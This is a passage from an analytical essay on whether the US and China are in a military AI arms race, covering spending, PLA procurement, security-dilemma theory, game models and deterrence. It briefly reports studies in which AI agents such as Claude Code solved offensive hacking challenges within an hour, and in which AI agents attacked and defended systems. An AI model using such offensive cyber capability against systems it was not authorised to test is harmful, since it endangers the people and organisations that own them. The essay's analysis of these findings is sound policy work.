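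If the rival adds one unit of arms, the first country eventually adds *k*/*a* units in response, and the rival then adds *l*/*b* units for each of those. If the product of the two fractions is less than one, meaning *ab* exceeds *kl*, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and both countries settle at a fixed level. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, each round is larger than the last and growth has no limit.

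In this example, *a* = *b* = 0.2, *g* = *h* = 1, and both countries start with no arms. If neither reacts to the other (*k* = *l* = 0), each arsenal stops growing when 0.2*x* = 1, at a level of 5. With *k* = *l* = 0.1, each settles at 10, so mutual fear doubles both arsenals but doesn't cause a runaway race. With *k* = *l* = 0.3, *kl* (0.09) exceeds *ab* (0.04), and both arsenals grow without limit.

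| Level of arms after | No reaction (*k* = *l* = 0) | Mild reaction (0.1) | Strong reaction (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 2 years | 1.65 | 1.81 | 2.21 |
| 5 years | 3.16 | 3.93 | 6.49 |
| 10 years | 4.32 | 6.32 | 17.18 |
| In the long run | 5 | 10 | No limit |

The three cases look much alike in the early years. Between the first year and the second, arms grow by 82 per cent even where the two countries ignore each other, compared with 111 per cent in the runaway case. Both figures are far above Wallace's threshold because both countries started from almost nothing. Military AI also started from almost nothing, so one or two years of rapid growth cannot show that the rivals are arming in response to each other.

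The level of arms alone also cannot show whether two countries are reacting to each other. If *g* and *h* both rise to 2 because, say, a war elsewhere has shown everyone the value of drones, two countries that ignore each other will each settle at 10, the same level that mild mutual reaction produced earlier.

How one country responds when the other changes course for its own reasons is more informative. If only *g* rises to 2 and neither country reacts to the other, the first country goes from 5 to 10 and its rival stays at 5. With mild reaction, the first country goes from 10 to about 16.7 and causes its rival to rise from 10 to about 13.3, though nothing in the rival's own circumstances has changed. Nobody has measured *k* and *l* for military AI, and the model reduces very different weapons to a single number, but it does help identify which evidence to look for.

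### What the United States is spending

The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. For fiscal 2027 it requested about four times as much, under a heading that may be broader. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the official figure as $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying forces under attack. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone programme, Replicator. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the group's budget at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million, which would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence office or programme.

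Growth on that scale passes any threshold Wallace had in mind, as does the 42 per cent increase that Bloomberg Government calculated for the whole defence request of $1.5 trillion. It is less clear how much of the request is for AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, divided the $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions. Only the $4.5 billion is named for something that clearly needs AI, and it is 0.3 per cent of the total request. Some of the drones will carry AI too, but most drones in use today are remotely piloted or follow simple programmed routes, as Scharre pointed out. AI's share of the budget has therefore either risen about fivefold since fiscal 2020 or fallen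 by more than half, depending on what one counts as AI.

The Pentagon also did not have the money when it announced these plans. Most of the drone funding depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). By June the department said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to fund its drones if Congress refused the money (Smith, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, 2026). In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation as a one-time investment, and Oliverio could not establish whether this was the same money.

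Congress wanted to spend more on drones but disliked the administration's method. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget*, described lawmakers as backing some of the administration's ambitions while resisting its plans for spending the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion above the regular request for a list of needs that included drones and munitions. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warned that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve progress in any of them.

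Other steps will be harder to reverse than a budget request. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring the services' drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin limited operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

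Production has lagged behind plans before. The Pentagon started Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but, by Scharre's account, got hundreds. In mid-2026 the US Army was acquiring 50,000 drones, while Ukraine was making four million a year. An analyst in Beijing who judged the American build-up by announced plans would have overestimated it.

### What China is spending

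China does not publish its spending on military AI. Its announced defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. *China's Defense Budget Keeps Growing While Economy Contracts* (2026), from the hawkish Washington research institute FDD, reports that China planned another increase for 2026, well above expected economic growth. The New York Times cited researchers who think that China's spending on military AI is comparable to America's, but nobody outside the Chinese government can confirm this.

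Procurement notices are the best evidence available. The PLA publishes many of its requests for proposals to reach companies it has not dealt with before. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and read a large part of them closely. The PLA asked for software to fuse data from many sensors, predict political unrest, propose targets, generate and detect deepfakes, and jam satellite signals. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

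Most of the requests had small budgets, many contracts ran for only three to six months, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They concluded that many requests were probably for trial purchases or prototypes, and that the PLA may have had low expectations for each project. China's overall spending could still be large, because secret programmes and major weapons would not appear in public notices.

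Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the three researchers' institute, has also studied who won contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. The leading contractors were still state-owned firms and research institutes, although Beijing has pressed the PLA for years to buy from private companies.

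The PLA has also built hardware. At a parade in September 2025 it showed underwater and aerial drones, unmanned ground vehicles, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets (The Decoder, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*). In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which gives priority to what the PLA calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned systems, according to the defence intelligence publisher Janes. On 30 July Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma (2026), *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quoting Xinhua).

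### What nobody can count

Counts of Chinese tenders depend heavily on method. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), a report by Datenna, which sells procurement data, found 1,617 tenders by searching more than 850,000 records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". Probasco and her colleagues combined keywords with a language model and found more than five times as many from a two-year period. They declined to count requests by type of technology or military task because many notices were too vague and others fitted several categories. The requests have since disappeared from the web, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

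American spending is no easier to measure. The Pentagon spreads its AI money across many programmes, and Scharre told Rodriguez that the department itself had no good figure for its total. A fighter jet's budget may pay for AI that nobody lists separately. Companies pay for much of the basic research and are becoming increasingly embedded in defence work, a trend Chatham House (2026) observed in several countries. When an armed force rents a commercial model that cost billions to train, only the rental fee appears in its accounts.

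Even a complete account of spending would not show how well the systems work. Analysts can compare two fleets by counting ships, but they cannot see whether one side has better software for coordinating a drone swarm. Procurement notices do not show whether the contractor delivered a working product. Each government therefore has to estimate its rival's strength, and if it estimates high to be safe, it may react to capabilities its rival does not have.

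### Who is reacting to whom?

Some of the American effort began as a response to China. Scharre recalled that the Pentagon adopted its "third offset" strategy in 2014 to make up for China's and Russia's larger forces with robotics and AI. The Senate appropriators put China first in their list of adversaries for 2027. But they also listed Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complained that the armed forces were slow to apply "lessons from modern battlefields".

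The war in Ukraine probably did more than China to cause the surge in the 2027 request. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, defended it by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop. Hegseth named the project to set up his new command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army, and his officials describe its mission as "winning the cost exchange". That problem comes from recent wars, in which cheap drones have destroyed expensive equipment and defenders have fired $4 million missiles at drones costing $35,000 or less. The war with Iran made the problem clearer, but it began on 28 February, too late to explain much of the budget the Pentagon published on 21 April.

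The clearest sign that China is reacting to the United States is in the PLA's procurement notices. Probasco and colleagues found a persistent emphasis on countering American advantages, with numerous requests for ways to detect US naval forces on and under the sea and to counteract US satellites. The PLA was responding to ships and satellites that the United States has had for decades. An AI programme can therefore be a response to the other side's older weapons, and an analyst who looked only for responses to AI would miss it. If the two countries are in an arms race, AI may be one of the means they use to compete.

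Other Chinese motives are domestic. The PLA wants decision-support systems partly because its leaders distrust the judgement of its officers. It also has its own timetable. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as the last major cycle before a 2035 deadline for basically completing the PLA's modernisation. The plan is the first since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, but *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (DigiChina, 2026) notes that Beijing's ambitions in high technology go back decades. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an article in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, treats understanding how AI strengthens forces as the key to gaining an operational advantage, which any army would seek from a new technology.

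Critics in Washington see China's domestic motives as less benign. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish research institute, argues that Beijing is investing in military technology for political goals opposed to American ones, including an invasion of Taiwan. If so, in Richardson's terms, *h* is large and *l* is small. American restraint would then do little to slow China, though it could slow China a great deal if *l* is large. The procurement notices fit either view, since China would want to find American submarines whether it planned to invade Taiwan or feared an American attack.

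Both countries are also learning from the same wars and buying from the same kind of industry. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that smaller wars speed up military AI competition by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities. Their judgement is qualitative, and they do not estimate the size of the effect. A war can also lead one rival to react to the other. When US forces used large language models to choose targets in Iran, Chinese officers saw both what the technology could do and what US forces could do with it. Budget figures cannot show how much of any Chinese response is due to each.

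The United States and China are rivals of comparable strength, so they meet the first part of the test. Washington's requested spending on drones and autonomy is growing abnormally fast, but China's published budget has risen more steadily and its spending on AI is unknown. Each side is modernising partly in reaction to the other, but also for ample reasons of its own. "Parallel modernisation with some mutual reaction" therefore describes the situation in 2026 better than "arms race", though that could change quickly.

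The 2027 request may help settle the question because it is close to a case where one country's *g* jumps for largely separate reasons. If China's orders for drones and drone defences climb soon afterwards, and its planners cite the American build-up, the evidence for an arms race will be much stronger. Xi's July speech came three months after the request, but the five-year plan had already set the same priorities. The best procurement data end in December 2024.

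### The uses of the phrase

Some critics focus less on whether the phrase "arms race" is accurate than on how people use it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this belief in both the United States and China. In 2025, for instance, members of Congress proposed barring American states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The proposal did not become law.

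The belief depends on three assumptions, and Abiri disputes all of them. The first is that a lead gained by deregulating will last, but the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation, whereas he thinks clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty. The third is that the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards a country gives up to get it, even though a lack of safeguards could help an enemy or a terrorist to misuse AI. He thinks the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

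Abiri avoids arguing about whether "arms race" is a fitting metaphor, and his evidence mostly concerns laws for civilian AI. The usual reply to critics of the phrase is that a company may exaggerate the Chinese threat to escape regulation while the PLA really is looking for American submarines. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI is profoundly changing what makes a country militarily powerful. If that is right, governments will compete over it whatever anyone calls the competition. Scharre, who rejects the term, agrees that the competition is real and dangerous. But this does not justify dropping safeguards, because a country in a real competition can still be harmed by its own unreliable weapons.

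Calling the competition an arms race may itself do some damage. Scharre warned in 2021 that armed forces that believe they are in a race might field AI before testing it properly. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemen. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was building a better aircraft of this kind. Armed forces would therefore still have some of the same reasons to hurry if they stopped talking about a race.

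## How does military AI create a security dilemma?

How strongly two rivals react to each other's arms depends partly on what those arms can do. Jervis thought the two most important factors were the offence-defence balance and whether a state can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, a state may be able to make itself safer without frightening others.

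### The four cases

One way Jervis measured the offence-defence balance was by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, one state's extra dollar leads its rival to spend 50 cents, the first state responds with 25 cents, and the increases in spending soon shrink towards zero. If it takes $1.50, the successive increases are $1.50, $2.25 and $3.38, and they keep growing.

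Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence, and they have been wrong in both directions. Before 1914, European governments expected attackers to win quickly, as they had in Bismarck's wars, and armed accordingly. Trenches and machine guns then stopped the attackers. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate, so they armed more slowly, and in 1940 German armour broke through in France.

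Combining the two variables gives four cases. Military AI covers so many systems that it belongs in all of them.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Most dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors would. *AI that finds and exploits software flaws, at least for now; perhaps large drone swarms* | A security dilemma, but both sides can be fairly safe. *Software that coordinates troops and guns along a well-fortified front* |
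| **They look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and defenders get some warning. *AI for hunting missile submarines, if it works well* | Safest. *AI that rewrites a country's own software to remove flaws* |

Some of these placements are debatable. Jervis put effective submarine hunting where he did because a submarine's missiles are not used to find other submarines, so a state that wanted to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent alone could choose not to build the means to hunt it. But navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping, so the PLA's requests for software to detect American undersea vessels do not prove that it wants to disarm the United States. Rewriting large bodies of code to make them more secure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as a possible use of AI, is easier to classify because it threatens nobody.

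*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which the danger does not rise steadily as attack gets easier. Two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. When attack is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be short and small. States do worst in between, where they need large forces to deter an attack and any war is also large. If the model is right, a moderate shift towards attack could do more harm than an extreme one.

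### Software that looks the same whatever it is for

In a 1903 memorandum quoted by Jervis, the British army considered railways near the Persian border. It wrote that Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage" if it alone built a line, but that Russia would gain "a considerable offensive advantage" if it alone did so, even though both lines would have carried troops in either direction.

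Software that recognises ships in satellite images could be described as defensive or offensive, and the code might be identical for both uses. China could use it to spot an approaching fleet or to support an invasion of Taiwan, and the United States could use it to defend Taiwan or to attack Chinese ports.

AI also removes some of the visible differences between military and civilian equipment, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, and a cargo vessel with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo vessel. Armed forces turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Vaynman and Volpe expect such conversions to take "hours rather than months"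 with AI. That is plausible for retraining a model, but converting a drone also requires physical work, such as fitting explosives.

Inspectors could learn more about a system's purpose from its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it. The same information would help a rival defeat the system, so neither government is likely to hand it over. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They add that governments can make technologies easier to tell apart, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos to survive an attack but kept the space rockets above ground to lift heavier loads, so outsiders could easily distinguish them.

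### Strength that nobody can count

A state that cannot judge a rival's intentions from the kind of weapons it buys may still learn something from the quantity. Jervis reasoned that where defence has the advantage, a peaceful state can often manage with fewer arms than its adversary, and a state that does so shows that it cannot or will not attack for now. (A large arsenal is weaker evidence, because frightened states build them too.)

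This clue is also hard to use with AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often off target. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cyber operations, even though researchers have tested it heavily in that area.

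Two states that want only to match each other can still start an arms build-up if they can't measure each other's strength accurately. If each has a strength of 100 but can judge the other's only to within 20 per cent, a cautious state will assume its rival could be at 120 and build to that level. The rival will then assume the first state could be at 144 and build to match, so the first must plan for a possible 173. Only cost limits this build-up, which wouldn't have started if both states could measure exactly.

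In 2018 Meserole suggested that armed forces could reduce the uncertainty by publicly demonstrating new abilities, and gave the example of a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones. Such a display shows that a force has at least those abilities, but a rival still has to guess how much more it can do.

### Sudden changes and civilian technology

States that can survive a surprise can wait to see what a rival does before they respond. Jervis illustrated this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

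Software updates give rivals less warning than shipbuilding did. Most battleships took years to build, and foreign observers could watch the work. An armed force can send new software to thousands of drones overnight without changing how they look.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how fast AI hacking abilities can change. In an earlier study, the researchers had given people a set of hacking challenges, eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among participants with technical backgrounds. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models operate a computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20. Some of the improvement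 came from replacing a chatbot that advises a person with an agent that does the work. But a foreign intelligence service that had judged the threat by the 2025 results would have badly underestimated it eight months later.

Hardware limits these jumps. A software update can't give an army drones it has not bought or sensors it has not installed, so a rival that tracks factories and deployments still knows a good deal about the army's capabilities.

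These advances come largely from companies that sell AI to all kinds of customers. A government can cancel a missile to reassure a rival, but it cannot easily stop its whole economy from developing better AI, and it would not want to. The Pentagon's January 2026 order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release tied American military strength closely to civilian progress. Chinese military planners now have a reason to worry about new American commercial models, even those that were not built for military use.

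Commercial development is reassuring in one way, because companies advertise what they make. Meserole considered markets an important source of information about AI and warned that separating the two economies would remove it. Vaynman and Volpe also expect major advances to remain visible, but they point out that a busy commercial sector makes military work easier to hide. Civilian progress also matters only as far as armed forces can use it. If Scharre is right that the American military is five to ten years behind the best commercial AI, much of the potential that worries Beijing will not reach the battlefield for some time.

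### Cutting tests to keep pace

Testing takes time, so a military that fears falling behind may field a system before finishing the tests. Its rival sees the new system in service and is tempted to shorten its own tests. Neither gains a lasting lead, and both end up with weapons they understand less well.

AI adds to this pressure because new versions appear often. If a full test programme takes a year and companies release a better model every three months, a force that completes every test will always field a model four releases old. AI is also harder to test than a gun or an engine. The National Academies explain that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour and that even experts cannot always predict what it will do.

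There is little evidence that armed forces are skipping AI tests because of a rival. The Osprey programme cut its tests to meet a schedule. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth called slowness more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which shows pressure to hurry, but the memo did not cancel any particular test. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety, but they are mainly concerned with the companies and governments trying to build AI more capable than people.

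Commanders also have good reasons to resist deploying unreliable weapons, which may fail in battle or kill the troops who use them. Kempkey and colleagues considered whether smaller wars would push governments to deploy AI they cannot fully control, and judged this plausible but "highly conditional". It would depend on how much speed and performance an armed force gives up for safety and how strongly it prefers predictable systems. The pressure is probably greatest where delay would be a serious disadvantage and a failure would do little harm, as with small expendable drones.

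Careful testing may also slow defenders more than attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, organisations that run critical services struggle to adopt AI for cyber defence because there are no standard quality checks for it. Attackers do not need such checks, since a failed attempt usually does them little harm. The more responsible side would then adopt AI more slowly, which would give it another reason to cut testing.

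### A game of building and restraint

A simple game shows how these mechanisms can lead two states to arm even though both would rather hold back. Each state decides whether to build a new military AI capability without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and show how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
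| **State builds** | 3 | 2 |

As in the Stag Hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint, but each should build if it expects the other to build. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore at least as good as building only if *p* is at least 2/3.

Being caught behind would be worse if attack had the advantage or if a rival's update could take effect before anyone noticed. If holding back alone is then worth −2 instead of 0, restraint is worth 6*p* − 2 and is the better choice only if *p* is at least 4/5. If the state could instead see a build-up in time to respond, so that holding back alone is worth 1, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1 and the threshold falls to 1/2. With the same 70 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back, a government would therefore hold back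 in the original game and when it expects good warning, but build if being caught behind were worse.

The mechanisms affect different parts of this calculation. Because updates can be sudden, a state that holds back alone loses more. A state is also less likely to believe that its rival is holding back when it can't see what the rival's software is for or measure the rival's strength, so *p* falls. The rival faces the same calculation, so each state must also consider how much the other trusts it.

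Raising the value of building alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Building is then the better choice whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or builds (2 against 0), so even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by building. Anyone who expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance is likely to see the competition this way.

When the obstacle is distrust, governments can make progress by giving each other evidence of restraint and improving early warning of a build-up. In a contest for advantage, they have to change the payoff from building. For example, a penalty of 2 for building alone would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the original game.

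Repeating the choice can have a similar effect, as Jervis noted. Suppose the two states choose each year whether to build, and each will build every year after it discovers that the other has built. A state that builds secretly gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 a year after that. If the rival finds out after one year, restraint is the better choice as long as the state values next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. If discovery takes four years, it must value them at least 76 per cent as much. Systems that are hard to inspect therefore make cheating more attractive and trust harder.

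Each government also needs to know whether its rival would be content with mutual restraint or would rather be ahead, but neither Washington nor Beijing can observe how much the other values a lead. If one would be content with restraint and the other would rather be ahead, the state that holds back gets a payoff of 0.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more. The question is relevant to AI because AI lets both attackers and defenders do far more of what they already do. One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has *N* flaws and each side searches independently and finds *x* of them, the attacker can expect to have *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N* zero-days.

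With ten flaws, the attacker has on average 1.6 zero-days (flaws it has found and the defender has not) when each side finds two, and 2.5 when each finds five. The average falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, because it misses fewer flaws.

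Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in their model of a land invasion. Attackers concentrate on gaps in the line until the defenders have enough troops to cover all of it. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both sides had spent twice as much, the defence might have done notably better.

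Missile attacks on a ship probably follow a different rule, because some interceptors miss and the ship cannot surround itself with an unbroken barrier of them. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors should produce two hits, and 100 against 100 should produce 20. Drone swarms may fall in between. Enough defending drones might close the airspace to attackers, since they could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this far from certain.

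Recent assessments mostly predict that AI will favour attackers in cyber operations first and defenders later. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit in the near term, but think the advantage may shift to defenders if they invest enough. AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, whereas repairs still require people to coordinate and to avoid breaking the systems they are fixing. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts a temporary advantage for attackers, but argues that large organisations and security companies will eventually benefit more because they hold the data needed to train defensive models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI is making attacks faster and larger in scale, but leaves open which side gains more, since that depends partly on who gets access to the best models and who funds defensive research. Lohn (2025),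 in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

Experiments give defenders some hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. If there were 100 such flaws and an attacker with an equally good tool found the same 77 as the defender, 16 of them would still be unpatched. If the attacker's discoveries were independent of the defender's, it could expect to find about 30 unpatched flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might well find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help the defender. In either case, the defender would do better if it patched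 everything it found.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a test in which AI agents attacked and defended systems at the same time. The researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the system running, and found no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success and the attackers' success in first breaking in. Although this does not prove that the two sides are equal, it counts against the common argument that attackers must come out ahead because they need only one flaw. Breaking in is also usually just the first of several steps, and a defender can detect an attacker at any of them. Many studies miss this because they measure how much AI helps attackers against targets that nobody is defending, a limitation that Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge in their own kind of test.

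None of these results shows who would win a war, because a country might easily break into its rival's networks and still be unable to take any territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to treat each form of conflict as having its own offence-defence balance.

In recent wars, the relative cost of drones and the defences against them favoured attackers. Some defenders fired missiles that cost more than 100 times as much as the drones they targeted, although cheaper defences would narrow the gap. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines the competition between quantity and quality, which RAND has modelled. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous jets that are each nine times as deadly. The figures fit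 Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, compared with 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the jets.

The formula assumes that every aircraft can fire at any opponent, which is seldom possible in real battles. It also gives the advantage to the side with more aircraft, whether that side is attacking or defending. An attacker can choose where to gather its drones, but a defender can buy cheap drones too. The evidence therefore supports a near-term advantage for attackers in parts of cyber operations, but does not settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in drone warfare. This uncertainty is itself a problem because both governments plan for the worst.

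### Could AI ease the dilemma?

AI could also help frightened states by improving their warning and defences. Jervis classed warning systems and hardened missile sites as purely defensive because neither makes it easier to strike first. AI that spots a rival's preparations sooner would move the game towards the version in which restraint makes sense with only a 50 per cent chance that the rival will hold back. Rendall and colleagues, who stress the dangers of racing, accept that very capable AI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might make leaders less likely to misjudge each other. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller points out that many steps to make a country's AI industry more resilient would not threaten other countries.

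Sarah Kreps goes further in the same volume. She argues that the main danger with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, because both governments would learn sooner how their capabilities compared. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement. Her argument depends on openness at least as much as on speed, and governments that fear losing a race have less reason to be open.

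Better sensors can also alarm a rival, because software that detects an approaching submarine can help find the missile submarines the rival relies on to deter a nuclear attack. Jervis saw that even a state with no wish to threaten those submarines might study how to hunt them, because it needs to know whether its own are safe. Cyber defenders have the same problem, since one of the best ways to test a network's security is to build tools that can break into it.

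A strong defence can also threaten other states. Jervis warned that a state that no longer fears retaliation can use its safety to exploit others, which is why some arms controllers of his time opposed defending cities against missiles. An AI-assisted missile shield would raise the same objection if only one side had it.

Warning of a build-up is more promising, especially if both sides have it, but some build-ups are easier to detect than others. AI can help analysts count a rival's drones in satellite images, but the images will not show what software the drones run.

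## How is military AI supposed to deter?

American officials hope that the AI that worries Beijing will also discourage it from attacking Taiwan. They argue that AI lets commanders make faster and better decisions and lets the armed forces use large numbers of cheap autonomous machines. China's leaders would then think an invasion was likely to fail and decide not to try.

Kathleen Hicks described the aim in January 2025, shortly before she left the Pentagon. According to Olay's *Deputy Defense Secretary outlines plan tied to strategic competition with China*, she wanted China's leaders to wake up each day, consider the risks of aggression and think, "Today is not the day", and to still think so in 2027, 2035 and 2049. Those years matter in Beijing's plans because 2027 is the PLA's centenary, 2035 is the deadline for its modernisation and 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic.

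Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave AI the main role in deterrence at a defence forum in December 2025. GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* quotes him as saying that AI could bring "decision superiority", meaning that US forces would see, understand, decide and act faster than an enemy. He also wanted a "denial defense" of unmanned systems that would make any assault on the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, prohibitively expensive for China.

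Most of this is deterrence by denial. Paparo also talked about imposing costs, which sounds like deterrence by punishment, but sinking landing ships with drones both imposes costs and stops the landing. Some officials make a broader claim. According to the Department of Defense, the briefing paper for an Indo-Pacific Command summit on AI predicted that the side able to develop and adapt algorithms fastest will decide future conflicts. If so, a known lead in AI might discourage an attack through deterrence by capability, regardless of which weapons used the AI.

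Military AI can deter an attack only if the adversary believes it works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing values a successful invasion at 10, a failed one at −10 and the status quo at 0. It gains by attacking only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent without American AI and 40 per cent with it. If Beijing is certain the AI works, it values an attack at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2, and holds back. If it thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that the AI works, it puts its chance of success at 55 per cent and the value of attacking at 1. It then attacks, even though the AI works and the invasion will probably fail.

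Beijing might attack even if it fully believed the AI would work. If it expected to lose Taiwan for good unless it acted, leaving things as they are might be worth −5 to Beijing instead of 0, and an attack worth −2 would be the better choice. Reassurance might remove that fear, but more drones would not.

### Does AI bring better decisions?

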